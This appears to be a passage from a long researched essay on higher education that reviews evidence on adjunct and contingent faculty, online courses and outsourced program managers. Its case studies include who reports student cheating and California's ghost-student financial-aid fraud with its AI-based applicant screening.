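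In *Does Cheaper Mean Better?*, Bettinger and Long (2010) studied individual students, using staffing changes as an instrumental variable. When a professor retires or takes a sabbatical, the department often fills the gap with an adjunct, so students who arrive that term get more adjunct teaching for reasons unrelated to their ability. Bettinger and Long found that adjuncts often had a small positive effect on whether students took more courses in the subject, especially in fields that lead to particular occupations. An accountant who teaches accounting in the evening may well make the subject more attractive than a professor who has never practised it.

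An earlier paper by the same two economists, on public four-year colleges in Ohio, found a small negative effect on average, according to Ehrenberg and Zhang. Part-timers and graduate assistants made students less likely to take further courses in the humanities but more likely to do so in some technical and professional fields. The later paper found a positive average effect, but in both papers the cheaper teachers did relatively well in practical subjects, so that finding is probably more reliable.

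The most favorable result for contingent teachers comes from Northwestern, a selective private university. Figlio, Schapiro and Soter compared each student's own results across subjects, and compared students who later took the same follow-on class. Students who took their first course in a subject with a teacher off the tenure track were more likely to take another, and did better in it. *Measuring Teaching Quality in Higher Education* (2021), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports later work in which Figlio and Schapiro found no apparent relationship between how well professors teach and how good their research is. They then raised the question a state legislator might ask: "Why have those high-priced scholars in the undergraduate classroom in the first place?" It is hard to justify having them there on Northwestern's classroom results alone.

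### Higher grades and weaker later results

The most detailed evidence comes from the public colleges of one anonymous state. The records cover about 156,000 students who entered between 2005 and 2010, and include who taught each student's first course in each subject. Teachers fall into four groups: tenured professors, tenure-track professors, contingent teachers with contracts longer than a year, and contingent teachers with contracts of a year or less. At the four-year colleges, nine in ten students had teachers from more than one group, so the analysis can compare a student's results in physics with a short-contract teacher to the same student's results in history with a professor. It also compares different teachers of the same course.

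The table gives the results for four-year colleges. Each figure is the difference from the result for a contingent teacher on a longer contract, with grades on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Who taught the first course | Grade in that course | Chance of taking another course in the subject | Grade in the next course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent, contract of a year or less | +0.16 | −1.7 points | −0.02 |
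| Tenure-track | −0.10 | +1.0 points | no clear difference |
| Tenured | −0.17 | +1.5 points | no clear difference |

Short-contract teachers gave grades a third of a point higher than tenured professors did, about the difference between a B and a B+. Their students were about three percentage points less likely to take another course in the subject, against an average of 43%, and those who did take one performed slightly worse in it. At the two-year colleges, first grades were also higher and fewer students continued, but there was no clear difference in how they did in the next course.

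If these estimates hold, a college that moves 1,000 first-course places from tenured professors to short-contract teachers would see about 44 more students pass the course and about 31 fewer go on to another in the subject. A dean judging the change by pass rates and average grades would consider it cheap and successful.

The most likely explanation is that a teacher whose next contract depends on student evaluations has good reason to mark generously or make the course easier. The records can't show anyone's motives. But at four-year colleges, students of short-contract teachers did worse in the next course, which would be unlikely if those teachers had taught the material better.

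The later effects are small, including a difference of two hundredths of a grade point. The more important finding is that first-course grades rank the groups of teachers in the opposite order from later enrolment. Teachers assign the grades that the college uses to judge their work. A college that relies on those grades checks every course but still fails at recognition, one of the four steps between an error and a correction. It would need to follow students into the next course, which takes a year or more and requires someone to think of doing it.

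The same records don't firmly establish whether short-contract teaching makes students more likely to drop out of college altogether, because the estimates vary by method. One method suggests that having only short-contract teachers in the first year, rather than contingent teachers on longer contracts, lowers a student's chance of returning by 8 percentage points at four-year colleges and 11 at two-year colleges. Another method, which compares students who took the same set of courses, puts the drop at 4 points at four-year colleges and roughly zero at two-year colleges.

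### The person or the working conditions

Weaker results among adjuncts' students could mean that colleges hire weaker teachers as adjuncts, or that the job makes good teachers worse. Zhu (2021), in *Limited Contracts, Limited Quality?*, distinguished between these explanations using data on first-semester students at public colleges in Arkansas. Adjuncts' students did significantly worse on several measures. Among people who had taught both as adjuncts and as full-time staff, the same teacher's students did better when the teacher was full-time.

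Teachers who move from adjunct to full-time work are usually more experienced after the move, which might explain some of the gain. The records from the anonymous state make that less likely, because students of more experienced teachers there were, if anything, less likely to take a second course. So working conditions probably matter apart from experience. Full-time teachers are more likely to have an office and regular hours for students, and to know what the department's other courses require.

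Hiring matters too. In the anonymous state's four-year colleges, students were about two percentage points more likely to continue in a subject if their first teacher had a doctorate rather than a bachelor's degree, and about one point more likely if the teacher worked full-time. Adjusting for these and a few other teacher characteristics eliminated the gap in continuation between students of tenured professors and students of contingent teachers on longer contracts. It also cut the extra gap for teachers on short contracts by more than half.

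This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. At Northwestern, most teachers off the tenure track had a long relationship with the university, and many probably worked full-time. In the anonymous state's four-year colleges, 30% of short-contract teachers worked full-time, 16% had a doctorate, and a fifth left after their first year. Both groups are called "non-tenure-track", but they have little else in common, so results for one are weak evidence about the other. Northwestern's more favorable result also applies to fewer students. AIR reports that at private four-year colleges where at least 65% of students attended part-time, 89% of faculty were contingent, compared with 61% at those with the smallest part-time share. Students at risk of not finishing are therefore more likely to attend the colleges that rely most on contingent staff.

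One result doesn't fit this account. Ehrenberg and Zhang found that graduation rates at public master's-level universities fell more with full-time contingent faculty than with part-timers, the opposite of what we would expect if part-time work were the whole problem. The reason may be that they compared colleges, while most of the other studies compared classes. When a college has fewer professors for its size, each has more students to advise and more of the curriculum to look after. This hurts the professors' own students as well as everyone else's, so a comparison of classes within the college shows no gap. Only a comparison between colleges, or of one college over time, could detect that kind of harm. But other causes are also hardest to rule out in these comparisons, so a college-wide loss is plausible but not well established.

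### Whether colleges ran out of scholars

The United States still had plenty of people with doctorates. Its universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, a federal census of new PhDs. That was about 38% more than in 2004, while the number of tenured and tenure-track posts grew by about 2% over nearly the same period. If each professor holds a post for 30 years, about 12,500 posts become vacant each year, or one for every four to five new doctorates.

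Many of those people never wanted to be professors, and some leave the country. At graduation, 33,765 of the 2024 group had a definite job or postdoctoral position in the United States. Excluding postdoctoral positions, the share of new PhDs' American jobs that are in academia has fallen over the past 20 years in every broad field of science and engineering, and growth in industry's share accounts for much of the difference. Still, the pool was large enough that colleges could have hired many more trained scholars than they did.

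The total combines a 65% rise in science and engineering doctorates between 2004 and 2024 with a 15% fall in doctorates in all other fields. Part of that fall is a drop in education doctorates between 2009 and 2011, but the humanities and arts also declined. Adjuncts make up 32% of faculty in liberal arts and humanities, compared with 3% in engineering, according to Johnson and Fuesting. The models would predict this pattern if poor career prospects discourage people from training, but it is weak evidence for them because undergraduates' interests and universities' decisions about how many doctoral students to admit could produce the same decline.

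Even with a plentiful supply of scholars, colleges don't always have them teach. Only 29% of adjuncts in Johnson and Fuesting's data have a doctorate. An earlier survey, from 2018, found that about a third had one and another 56% had a master's as their highest degree (TIAA Institute, 2019). Among tenured and tenure-track professors at the anonymous state's four-year colleges, 88% had a doctorate. So some knowledge left the classroom even as the country produced more of it, though a master's degree may be enough to teach an introductory course.

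The larger loss was in the time teachers spent at a college and their attachment to it. The median adjunct teaches five credit hours a term, or one to two courses. In the anonymous state, short-contract teachers earned more than half their income outside college teaching. Colby finds that 76% of part-time contingent faculty have contracts of less than a year with no right of renewal, and 70% of the colleges in Johnson and Fuesting's data cancel an adjunct's course, without pay, if too few students sign up. People in this position have little reason to learn how their course fits with the next one, and they may have left by the time their former students struggle in it. The next section covers whether they speak up about the problems they do see.

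### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A college that regrets relying on adjuncts can, if it has the money and is willing to spend it, advertise a permanent post and choose among qualified applicants, some of whom already teach there. In the earlier 100-expert example, by contrast, extra experts took eight years to arrive. Adjuncts also stay in practice, because each course they teach maintains the knowledge they would need to judge someone else's course, whereas an expert whose work goes to AI may stop doing that work entirely.

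Colleges cut back on secure senior posts and hired more juniors, as the 40% rise in graduate student employees shows. In Garicano and Rayo's terms, the bargain between junior and master survived, because graduate students still did cheap and useful work in return for their training. AI, by contrast, threatens this junior work first. If software takes over marking and introductory teaching, universities will have less reason to admit so many doctoral students, and the surplus of scholars that softened the effects of the shift to adjuncts could shrink. This is a conjecture that the record of adjunctification can't test, because the junior jobs never went away.

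AI can also remove the person altogether. An adjunct who marks forty essays will notice if half the class has misunderstood the same idea, even if she isn't paid to address it. When software marks the essays, nobody notices unless the college asks someone to look or builds a system to flag it.

Software has some advantages over adjuncts. It can mark every script to the same standard and keep a complete record, and it has no job that depends on good student evaluations, although the company that sells it may want satisfied customers. If it also explains the material better than a tired teacher with two other employers, students may gain from the change. The evidence from colleges isn't enough to tell whether they would. It does show that moderate harm can follow when an institution gives up its staff's time and attachment while qualified people remain easy to hire, and that grades, which colleges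 collect most readily, can improve despite that harm.

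## Whether insecure staff notice and report failures

Student cheating is a convenient test of whether teachers on short contracts report the problems they see. Colleges ask all teachers to report it, whether or not their jobs are secure, but reporting takes time, and a teacher who says nothing will probably not be penalized.

### Who reports cheating

Blau and co-authors (2018) surveyed 223 business school teachers in three types of post. *Is this in my contract?* (Crossman, 2019) gives the share of each group who reported misconduct.

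| Type of post | Teachers surveyed | Share who reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time adjunct | 71 | 20% | 14 |
| Tenured or tenure-track | 66 | 33% | 22 |
| Full-time contingent | 86 | 51% | 44 |

Tenured and tenure-track professors reported less than full-time contingent teachers, who can lose their jobs when a contract runs out. Being at the college full-time seems to matter more than being hard to dismiss, perhaps because a full-time teacher is around to gather evidence, meet the student and ask a colleague what to do.

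The sample is small and comes from one field. The 13-point gap between adjuncts and tenured or tenure-track professors has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could be due to chance. In their summary, Blau and co-authors emphasize only the high rate among full-time contingent teachers. The 31-point gap between that group and adjuncts is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean adjuncts are less willing to report. The full-time contingent teachers also had heavier course loads and larger classes, and perceived more of three kinds of cheating. If the percentages count teachers who have ever reported a student, a teacher who was no more willing to report than the adjuncts, but had taught three times as many courses, would have about a 50% chance of having done so.

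Adjuncts may also notice less. Crossman cites a 2009 survey in which part-timers gave lower estimates than full-timers of how many students cheat, and were more likely to believe that their college applied its rules consistently. She suggests they may be naive about the extent of the problem. But full-time staff often fail to report cheating too. In two other studies she cites, at least three quarters of teachers who suspected cheating did not report it officially.

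### What a report costs an adjunct

Crossman had taught part-time for over ten years at a research university in Western Canada, and much of her paper is about her own cases. The first time she suspected plagiarism in a graduate course, she did not know what to do. Her contract and welcome letter didn't mention it, and the university's website had the policy but not the procedure. She eventually learned the procedure from colleagues, but a newer adjunct might not have had colleagues to ask.

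Gathering the initial evidence took the teacher one or two hours. Sometimes the head of department then asked for a rewritten assignment instead of a formal case. Supporting the student, marking the new version and changing the grade took another five to ten hours, often up to a month after her contract and pay had ended. A formal case took up to four hours of documentation and up to an hour talking with the student. The more lenient option could therefore take more of her time, and four cases handled this way in one class would take 24 to 48 hours, much of it unpaid.

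She also worried that students would give her lower evaluations, and that the university would see her as a "squeaky wheel" and not hire her again. This is one person's account, and she reported her cases anyway. She considers her own position a best case because she had experience, connections and supportive senior colleagues. Fear for one's job may matter less than she suggests. When researchers asked 127 American faculty why teachers keep quiet, the top reasons were weak evidence, stress, the burden of formal hearings and lack of time. Those reasons apply to professors too, although professors are on salary while they deal with them.

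Some evidence supports her worry about evaluations. In AAUP's *The Whistleblower Effect*, Aroian and Brown studied 32 instructors at the University of Texas at Austin who had each reported at least three students in one semester, before the class filled in its ratings. They compared those ratings with the same instructor's ratings for the same course in a semester with no reports. The classes had 8,940 students in total. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.95 without reports and 3.75 with them, though Aroian and Brown had expected no difference.

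Three angry students could not have caused this by themselves, because the classes averaged about 150 students in the semesters with reports. If everyone filled in the form, three students giving a 1 instead of a 4 would lower the average by only 0.06. Aroian and Brown think that students who get caught complain to their classmates without mentioning that they cheated. Something else about the semester, such as a confusing course or an unreasonable assignment, could also have led to both cheating and low ratings. Comparing each instructor's semesters with one another doesn't rule this out, and Aroian and Brown call their findings "hardly definitive".

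If the effect is real, an adjunct who reports early may get lower ratings and lose her next contract. She can protect her ratings by waiting until students have submitted them, but her contract is nearly over by then, so she would be handling the report unpaid.

### Who has a say in running the college

Some problems affect more than one student's essay, such as a badly designed course or a careless approach to online teaching. Faculty usually raise these with the administration through an elected senate or council. In 2021, just over 14% of institutions let part-time faculty participate fully in governance, down about five percentage points from 2001, according to Higher Ed Dive's account of an AAUP survey. Over the same period, the AAUP found that the share of four-year institutions with senates rose from 74.8% to 89.3%.

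Full-time contingent faculty have more of a say. Inside Higher Ed reports that all full-time contingent faculty could vote at 76% of four-year institutions with a senate or council, and that contingent faculty could serve at 70%. Part-timers are about half of all faculty, but they made up only 0.9% of senate chairs and other governance leaders in the AAUP's survey. Formal rights are only a rough guide to influence, because senate meetings are unpaid work for adjuncts and many might stay away even if they can vote.

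### Ghost students in California

California's 116 community colleges show what can happen after teachers notice fraud. The colleges admit nearly everyone who applies, and many of their classes moved online during the pandemic. Fraudsters began enrolling under invented or stolen identities, which colleges call ghost students, and staying just long enough to collect financial aid. They often submitted AI-written work to pass as real students.

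Kim Rich, a professor and department chair at Pierce College in Los Angeles, was among the first to notice fake students. In the summer of 2021, several students in her online class submitted identical assignments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fake students enrolled in community colleges. One bot-sleuthing professor fights back*. She found that they were also enrolled in the same other classes, which ordinary plagiarism wouldn't explain. That October she raised the enrollment limit on a colleague's class, and it filled within 48 hours. She began searching class lists for odd names and traced some students' profile pictures to other people, including one who had died.

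Professors at other colleges saw similar patterns that summer. The state chancellor's office, which oversees the colleges, estimated that 20% of recent traffic on its application website was malicious. Rich was unusually well placed to work out what was happening in the classes because she had taught at Pierce since 2008, had worked with detectives on identity theft, and looked through other teachers' class lists as a chair. An adjunct with a single online class might well have mistaken the identical assignments for plagiarism.

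Pierce's administrators asked Rich to present her findings. A vice president then suggested that teachers of late-starting classes require some interaction in the first week, and told them to drop inactive students who didn't reply within 24 hours. She also said it was hard to expose a fake student without invading a real one's privacy. Rich and other faculty said administrators contacted her in October and then did not follow up. The district said it reviewed all such concerns as quickly as possible. When an official announced that winter enrolment had reached 93% of the previous winter's, Rich asked, "But what percentage are fake students?" She submitted her resignation as chair, partly out of frustration. Another Pierce professor criticised the college's response, but only anonymously.

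Teachers here had managed two of the four steps between an error and a correction: recognition and reporting. The weak step was action, and Rich's seniority did not fix it. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) reports that only 16 of the 40 students in one of Rich's classes in spring 2025 were real. Elizabeth Smith, a professor at Southwestern College, began that term with 104 students enrolled or on waiting lists for two online classes and had 15 left after two weeks of checking, according to The Hechinger Report.

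Colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million in aid that they could not recover, according to Lurye (2025), in *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI to collect $9,000*. Nearly one in five of these applications therefore led to a suspected fake enrolment. The loss averages about $50 per suspected fake enrolment, which suggests that most resulted in no aid being paid.

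Shasta Scout's *Fake student aid* (2025) puts the losses over 12 months at more than $13 million. A finance executive at the chancellor's office called the fraud "relatively small", and it was about 0.4% of the roughly $3.2 billion in aid. But that percentage doesn't account for the weeks teachers spent investigating, the real students who couldn't get into full classes, or the victims of identity theft. Lurye describes a San Francisco woman who found a loan of over $9,000 in her name for study at a California college. She later lost her job and tried to enrol at City College of San Francisco, where every class was full.

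### Reasons not to look

California pays its community colleges partly by enrolment, so a college that removes fake students may lose money. "If you are aggressively pursuing it, you're literally punished by the state," Sarah Thompson, then vice president of a statewide faculty association, told LPC Express News, a student newspaper. The newspaper reports that she had repeatedly warned the state chancellor without success, and that some districts ignored the fraud on purpose. The incentive alone doesn't show that anyone acted on it, and some colleges did remove fake students. Southwestern identified about 1,600 suspects among 26,000 enrolments and dropped them all until they could prove who they were, which few did. The California State Auditor has since included the effect of removing fake students on college funding in the scope of *2025-119 California Community Colleges*.

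Individual teachers have a similar incentive. Southwestern distributes aid in the third week of term, so teachers can prevent the theft by dropping fake students before then. But the Hechinger Report found that teachers worried the college might cancel their classes if the empty seats didn't fill. An adjunct as thorough as Smith, with 15 real students across two classes, could lose both classes and the pay for them.

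Some adjuncts work in ways that give them little chance of noticing failures. Lost Coast Outpost's *These Part-Time Professors Make Big Money Teaching Dozens of Classes Online* (2026) describes an astronomy adjunct who teaches roughly 50 online classes and labs for colleges across the country. He grades nothing by hand. Software marks the quizzes, and for written work he usually relies on an algorithm that checks only whether the student submitted something. An AI-written assignment or a blank page would pass that check, though nobody has reported ghost students in his classes.

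He is an extreme case. Reporters used public payroll records to identify 72 people who taught at five or more California districts or universities in 2024. The chancellor then told college leaders that they had no systematic way to track such teachers, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Why Students Might Lose Access to Financial Aid* (2026). Part-timers outnumber full-timers in every community college district in the state. Yet most of the teachers who spoke publicly about ghost students seem to have served for a long time or held an official role. Adjuncts may have seen less of the problem or been more afraid to speak, or reporters may tend to call department chairs.

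### What the AI screening achieved

In July 2025, four years after Rich's first suspicions, the college system began using AI software from N2N to screen applicants. The software checks identities against databases and looks for patterns in the applications. Fraudsters, for instance, tend to fill in as few fields as they can, while real students list their old schools and addresses. Early in the rollout, the software had flagged 79,016 of more than half a million applications (Gerut, 2025, *AI tracked down nearly 80,000 ‘ghost students’ trying to enroll*). The share flagged ranged from 7.6% in the Santa Barbara district to 65.3% in the small Lassen district.

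Losses then fell sharply, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026).

| Measure | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal aid lost to fraud | $5.6 million | $1.5 million |
| State aid lost to fraud | $0.9 million | $0.33 million |
| Suspect applications in the Sacramento district | 64% | 12% |

Total losses fell by about 70%. Some of that drop may disappear as colleges find more of the fraud. In March 2025 they had counted nearly $4 million in losses for the year so far, but the total for January to March later rose to $6.5 million. The 2026 figure would have to more than triple to reach $6.5 million, so most of the improvement is probably real.

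It is harder to establish how much of this is due to the software. By May 2026 only about two thirds of colleges used N2N's product, and Los Angeles used a competitor's. The state had also improved the filter on its application website, and districts had added their own checks. About half of students were verifying their identity, a step due to become mandatory that July. A spokesman for the Sacramento district said it was hard to identify any one thing that made the difference. N2N's chief executive estimates that his software has prevented over $34 million in fraud since the summer of 2025. That is more than twice what colleges reported losing in their worst 12 months, so the estimate presumably includes many attempts that older checks would have stopped.

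The fraud has continued. In October 2026 federal officials charged five people in an international scheme and uncovered over 830,000 fake student accounts, according to KFBK News Radio's *DOJ’s ‘Operation Ghostbusters’ Takes Aim At Massive Student Aid Scam* (2026). In November a suspected fraud ring led the Grossmont-Cuyamaca district, near San Diego, to call in law enforcement and move some online classes in person, according to O'Connor and McWhinney's *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* (2026).

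### Whether software makes the teachers' vigilance unnecessary

Arguably, teachers were never the right people to catch ghost students. A central system can compare applications across the state and reject a fake before it takes anyone's seat, while a teacher sees only one class, after it has filled. The system can also use evidence that teachers don't have. In San Diego, an applicant appeared on a video call with a valid-looking ID that matched their face. College staff grew suspicious only because the same person seemed to log in from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next. Many teachers would gladly hand over the job. Rich said that catching fake students was not what the college had hired her to do, and Southwestern's president wanted the state to take on much of the burden.

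For identity fraud, this argument is mostly right. Losses fell after the state and the colleges strengthened their screening, whereas four years of teachers checking class lists had not stopped the growth. But the state bought the software only after teachers, legislators and reporters had made the problem hard to ignore. Teachers had noticed a kind of fraud that their colleges' systems missed, and the next new kind may also appear in a classroom first.

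Screening also produces errors that someone has to correct. If, hypothetically, it had wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 420,000 applicants it passed in those early weeks, about 4,200 more real people would have had to prove their identity. Mai reports in *CCSF and State Officials Block Over 25,000 Fraudulent Enrollments* that some real students at City College of San Francisco struggled to do so. LAist's *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later* (2026) reports that updated federal fraud checks delayed aid notices by several weeks in 2026. Central oversight can also lose staff. In March 2025, near the peak of the fraud, the Trump administration fired more than 300 people from the federal student aid office.

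The colleges also cannot count the fraudsters who fool the software, so reported fraud could fall because the fakes have become more convincing. They could check by contacting students. Kevin Alston, who teaches business at Southwestern, once phoned some who had submitted no work. One said he had left California and wasn't taking the class, and Alston concluded that someone had re-enrolled him using his old student ID. A college could ask teachers to call the students in a random sample of online classes, including those who hand in work, and compare the results with the software's flags. It would need to pay adjuncts for the time and promise not to cancel their classes if half the students turned out to be fake.

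## What online degree programs saved and what they cut

Ghost students got in mainly through online classes, which colleges have expanded since the 1990s, partly hoping to escape cost disease. Any number of people can watch a recorded lecture, so if a recording were all a course needed, colleges could teach more students each year without hiring more teachers or cheaper ones.

### Where the savings come from

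An online course costs a lot to develop but little to offer to one more student. The college's cost per student includes a share of the development cost, which shrinks as enrollment grows, and a share of a teacher's pay, which depends on class size.

Suppose a course costs $100,000 to build (an invented figure). Under the rough estimates given earlier, a professor earns $10,000 for teaching one course and a part-timer earns $4,000. In a classroom of 25 students, a professor costs $400 per student.

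| Online version | Teaching cost per student | Saving per student | Students needed to recover $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, classes of 25 | $400 | none | never recovered |
| Professor, classes of 50 | $200 | $200 | 500 |
| Part-timer, classes of 25 | $160 | $240 | 417 |
| Part-timer, classes of 50 | $80 | $320 | 313 |

Moving the professor online with the same 25 students saves nothing on teaching. It may save on classrooms, but the example leaves out classroom costs, along with marketing and technical support. Otherwise the savings come from larger classes and cheaper teachers. The college can use cheaper teachers more easily if it unbundles the job, splitting it into separate tasks for different people or for software. An expert designs the course once, and part-timers teach it from the same materials.

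A college also saves more the longer it leaves a course unchanged, because every rebuild costs money. This caused friction at the University of Southern California (USC), which ran many of its online degrees with an OPM called 2U. The company hoped for material it could reuse for years, while full-time professors preferred material that would need updating. Some deans reduced the tension by hiring more part-timers, according to the James G. Martin Center's *USC Says “Goodbye, 2U”*. James Moore, a retired vice dean of engineering at USC, writes there that contingent teachers are "less free than their permanent-employment colleagues to say 'no'". Moore's school had resisted working with 2U, so he is not a neutral witness, but the incentive he describes follows from the cost of rebuilding courses.

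### Prices after the 50 percent rule ended

Under the 50 percent rule of 1992, a college that taught more than half its courses at a distance could not offer its students federal financial aid. The government began granting waivers in 1998 and dropped the rule in 2006.

Deming, Goldin and colleagues (2015) report in *Can Online Learning Bend the Higher Education Cost Curve?* that the median price of a full-time online undergraduate education fell by 34% after inflation between 2006 and 2013. Over the same period, the price of a traditional education at large private colleges fell by about 8%, and tuition at non-selective public four-year colleges rose by 9.2%.

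They also compared campuses of the same public institution in the same year. A campus whose share of fully online students was 10 percentage points higher charged about 1.4% less, which implies that a fully online campus would charge roughly 13% less than one with no fully online students. Penn State's online campus charged $13,466 in 2013, 22% less than the main campus but only 7% less than a regional campus in Harrisburg. Among private colleges, the same comparison showed no clear difference, perhaps because many for-profit chains charge one price everywhere.

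Prices could have fallen even if online teaching did not become cheaper to provide, because ending the rule let in new competitors. The degree may also have been worth less. In a separate experiment, several of the same economists sent employers fictitious résumés. Employers were less likely to contact applicants with business degrees from online for-profit colleges than otherwise identical applicants with business degrees from non-selective public colleges. Still, students who wanted an online degree paid less for it, and some probably could not have attended a campus at any price.

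### The same course online and in person

Students who choose online courses tend to be older and are more likely to have jobs, so comparing their grades with those of classroom students is a poor way to judge the courses. Bettinger, Fox and colleagues avoided this problem in *Changing Distributions* (2015) by using records of over 230,000 students at DeVry University, a large for-profit college, between 2009 and 2013. DeVry taught each course both online and in classrooms, with the same syllabus, textbook, assignments and class size. In the online version, discussion boards replaced class discussion and standard videos replaced much of the lecturing.

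DeVry offered each course online every term, but each campus taught it in person only in some terms. Some students therefore took a course online because their nearest campus wasn't teaching it that term. Bettinger and colleagues used this variation as an instrumental variable. Their preferred version also used students' distance from campus, because a local class matters less to those who live far away.

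Taking a course online lowered a student's grade by 0.44 points on the four-point scale in the preferred estimate and by 0.38 in a simpler one. The smaller figure is the difference between a B− and a C. Grades in the next term fell by 0.13 to 0.17 points. The chance of still being enrolled a year later, which averaged 69%, fell by 3 to 11 percentage points. Course grades fell more for weaker students, and the drop was about 0.12 points smaller for each extra point in a student's previous grade average.

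Grades are a poor measure when teachers set them freely, as the evidence on short-contract faculty showed. DeVry limited this problem with common marking rubrics and, in many courses, standard tests. The enrollment figures don't depend on a professor's marking. The results apply to students who would have taken the class in person if they could, about 27% of enrollments, and not to people whose only alternative was no college. They also describe online teaching as it was by 2013, mostly through discussion boards.

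DeVry kept class sizes the same, so the study measures the effect of teaching online without the effect of the larger classes that make online courses cheap. A college that also doubled its class sizes might see larger losses than DeVry did.

Individual professors made less difference online. In person, students of a professor one standard deviation above average earned grades 0.32 points higher than students of an average professor, compared with 0.24 points higher online. Among professors who taught both ways, the figures were closer, at 0.27 in person and 0.23 online. Bettinger and colleagues suggest that shared lectures, and in some cases shared scripts, made online professors more alike, and that they may have had fewer chances to influence their students.

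This is limited evidence that online professors had less room to use their own judgement. The measure captures anything about a professor that affects grades, including generous marking. Less variation can also be good, since a standard course protects students from the worst teachers. About three quarters of the variation remained even though online professors shared much of their material, so the work they still did themselves, such as answering questions and following up with students who had gone quiet, may have mattered a good deal.

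When courses use standard material, only the people who control the syllabus can correct a mistake for everyone. DeVry's records contain about 168,000 class sections of 750 courses, or some 224 sections per course, so hundreds of teachers may meet the same error, and each can correct it only for their own class. This arrangement is efficient only if teachers report errors and the designers act on the reports, and part-time teachers have little reason to report them.

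### Paying contractors with tuition

Colleges that could not afford to build online programs turned to online program managers (OPMs), which often pay the start-up costs and recover them from tuition over the following years. According to GAO, the number of new arrangements grew from at least 20 in 2010 to at least 165 in 2020, and about 90% of the client colleges were public or nonprofit.

Hamilton, Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *The Private Side of Public Universities*, studied 229 contracts between outside providers and 117 public universities. Providers that took a share of revenue received between 20% and 94% of it. The provider's role was hard for students to see. The researchers checked 138 contracts against university websites. For 30 of them, the site did not mention the provider's role anywhere, and only four had a clear explanation on the main page for online study.

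Since 1992, federal law has banned colleges from paying recruiters according to how many students they enroll, because such payments encourage recruiters to sign up people who are unlikely to benefit. Paying a company a share of tuition is very close to this, but in 2011 the Department of Education announced that it would allow tuition sharing if the company also provided other services, such as technology or career counselling. The exception gives colleges a reason to hand over more of their work, since a company that only recruits can't take a share of tuition.

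The department had few ways to check whether colleges met these conditions. It relied mainly on the colleges' annual audits, but GAO found that the auditors' instructions mentioned neither OPMs nor the 2011 guidance. Colleges also did not always report their OPM arrangements. The department agreed to improve its instructions, and the White House budget office gave auditors new guidance in 2023. That year the department also tried to extend stricter audit rules to companies that recruit students, but withdrew the plan within months.

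The Century Foundation, a think tank that favors tighter regulation of OPMs, collected contracts from 29 institutions in 2023 and 2024. Most still shared tuition, at rates from 30% to 82%. Ten institutions had contracts that ran for at least ten years or had no end date. Lamar University in Texas began with a three-year agreement in 2014 that gave its OPM 30% of undergraduate tuition. By 2020 it had a seven-year agreement with an automatic three-year renewal, which covered about 30 more programs and gave the OPM 40% of undergraduate tuition.

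Lamar may have been a satisfied customer, since it added 30 programs. Satisfaction doesn't explain as easily why another university was negotiating a renewal that would give the company a larger share of tuition. An official there told the Century Foundation that the company was neglecting some of the university's programs and that they had too few students as a result. The company replied that it was following industry standards.

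### Who checked the contractors in California

The best evidence on how colleges supervise online program managers (OPMs) comes from the California State Auditor's *University of California* (2024). The university system had 51 OPM contracts at the start of 2023, and auditors examined the 30 at five campuses. University faculty taught the degree programs, but under 15 of the contracts the company taught the courses. All 15 were in extension units, which offer continuing education such as coding boot camps. The university's accreditor advises against letting contractors choose instructors, yet the company chose them under 14 of the 15 contracts.

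Four of the five extension units had a process for vetting those instructors. Santa Barbara's had none, because it trusted the companies to provide good teaching. It also argued that more checks could reduce the economic benefit of using them. At Davis, a typical instructor review took 90 minutes to two hours.

The units had a process for approving instructors but did not always follow it. Auditors looked at 13 courses at Berkeley, Los Angeles and San Diego, and for eight of them the units had skipped steps or could not show that they had completed them. The units blamed staff turnover and poor record-keeping. At San Diego, a program manager had left while an approval was pending and may not have told his successor about it. At Los Angeles, a director's abrupt departure also disrupted the paperwork.

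Berkeley's extension unit also failed to check its own income. One contract entitled it to 20% of the revenue, but in 2021–22 it received 14% of what the company reported collecting. If the whole gap was an underpayment, the unit lost 30% of the money it was due. Students who paid in instalments may account for part of the gap. The accounting department assumed the academic department was checking the figures, but the academic department had no process for doing so.

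The university had given the work to a contractor without making anyone clearly responsible for checking it, and the check lapsed when one person left. Oversight therefore failed at the first of the four steps described earlier. Lost expertise had little to do with these failures, since many people at Berkeley can calculate 20% of a sum or read an instructor's résumé.

Failures of this kind are also relatively easy to fix. A year after the audit, the California State Auditor accepted that Berkeley had a process for verifying its revenue and that the university system had a policy for reviewing OPM courses and instructors. The auditor had also recommended that the system discourage tuition sharing for graduate and extension programs. The system declined and kept to the exceptions in federal law, which left the companies' incentive to recruit in place.

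### Whether colleges could take the work back

Many colleges that outsourced their online programs had never had the skills to run them, so they didn't lose those skills by outsourcing. *Why Do Universities Outsource Management of Their Online Programs?* (2024) reports interviews with 32 heads of online learning at American universities. The reason they most often gave for outsourcing was the need to catch up quickly with competitors, followed by the need for start-up money and gaps in their own abilities, especially in marketing. Nearly half of the universities intended from the start to learn from the company they hired so that they could eventually manage without it, which takes more skill than supervising a contractor.

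Universities may not achieve what they intend, and those with a head of online learning are probably better prepared than most. But unlike replacing professors with adjuncts, hiring a contractor could add to what a college knew, provided that the college had staff in a position to learn from it. The dean of Davis's extension unit told the state auditors that OPMs had helped the unit modernize its own marketing.

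USC is a well-documented case of a university that took back work it had outsourced. Its social work school began an online master's degree with 2U in 2010 and grew from about 900 students to 3,500 by 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Online degrees made USC the world’s biggest social work school* (2019). 2U took 60% of the online tuition, which came to almost $70,000 from a student paying the full $116,000 for the two-year degree. The company invested up to $10 million in a new program and could recover that from its share of about 144 such students' tuition, before running costs.

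The school had to keep its classes full to cover its costs. Meanwhile, 2U signed up other universities to offer cheaper social work degrees, which drew applicants away from USC. The school admitted more and more people who did not meet its stated requirements, until they made up about 40% of new students. According to Moore, USC had kept control of admissions, so this was the university's decision, although its contract and costs put pressure on it to admit them.

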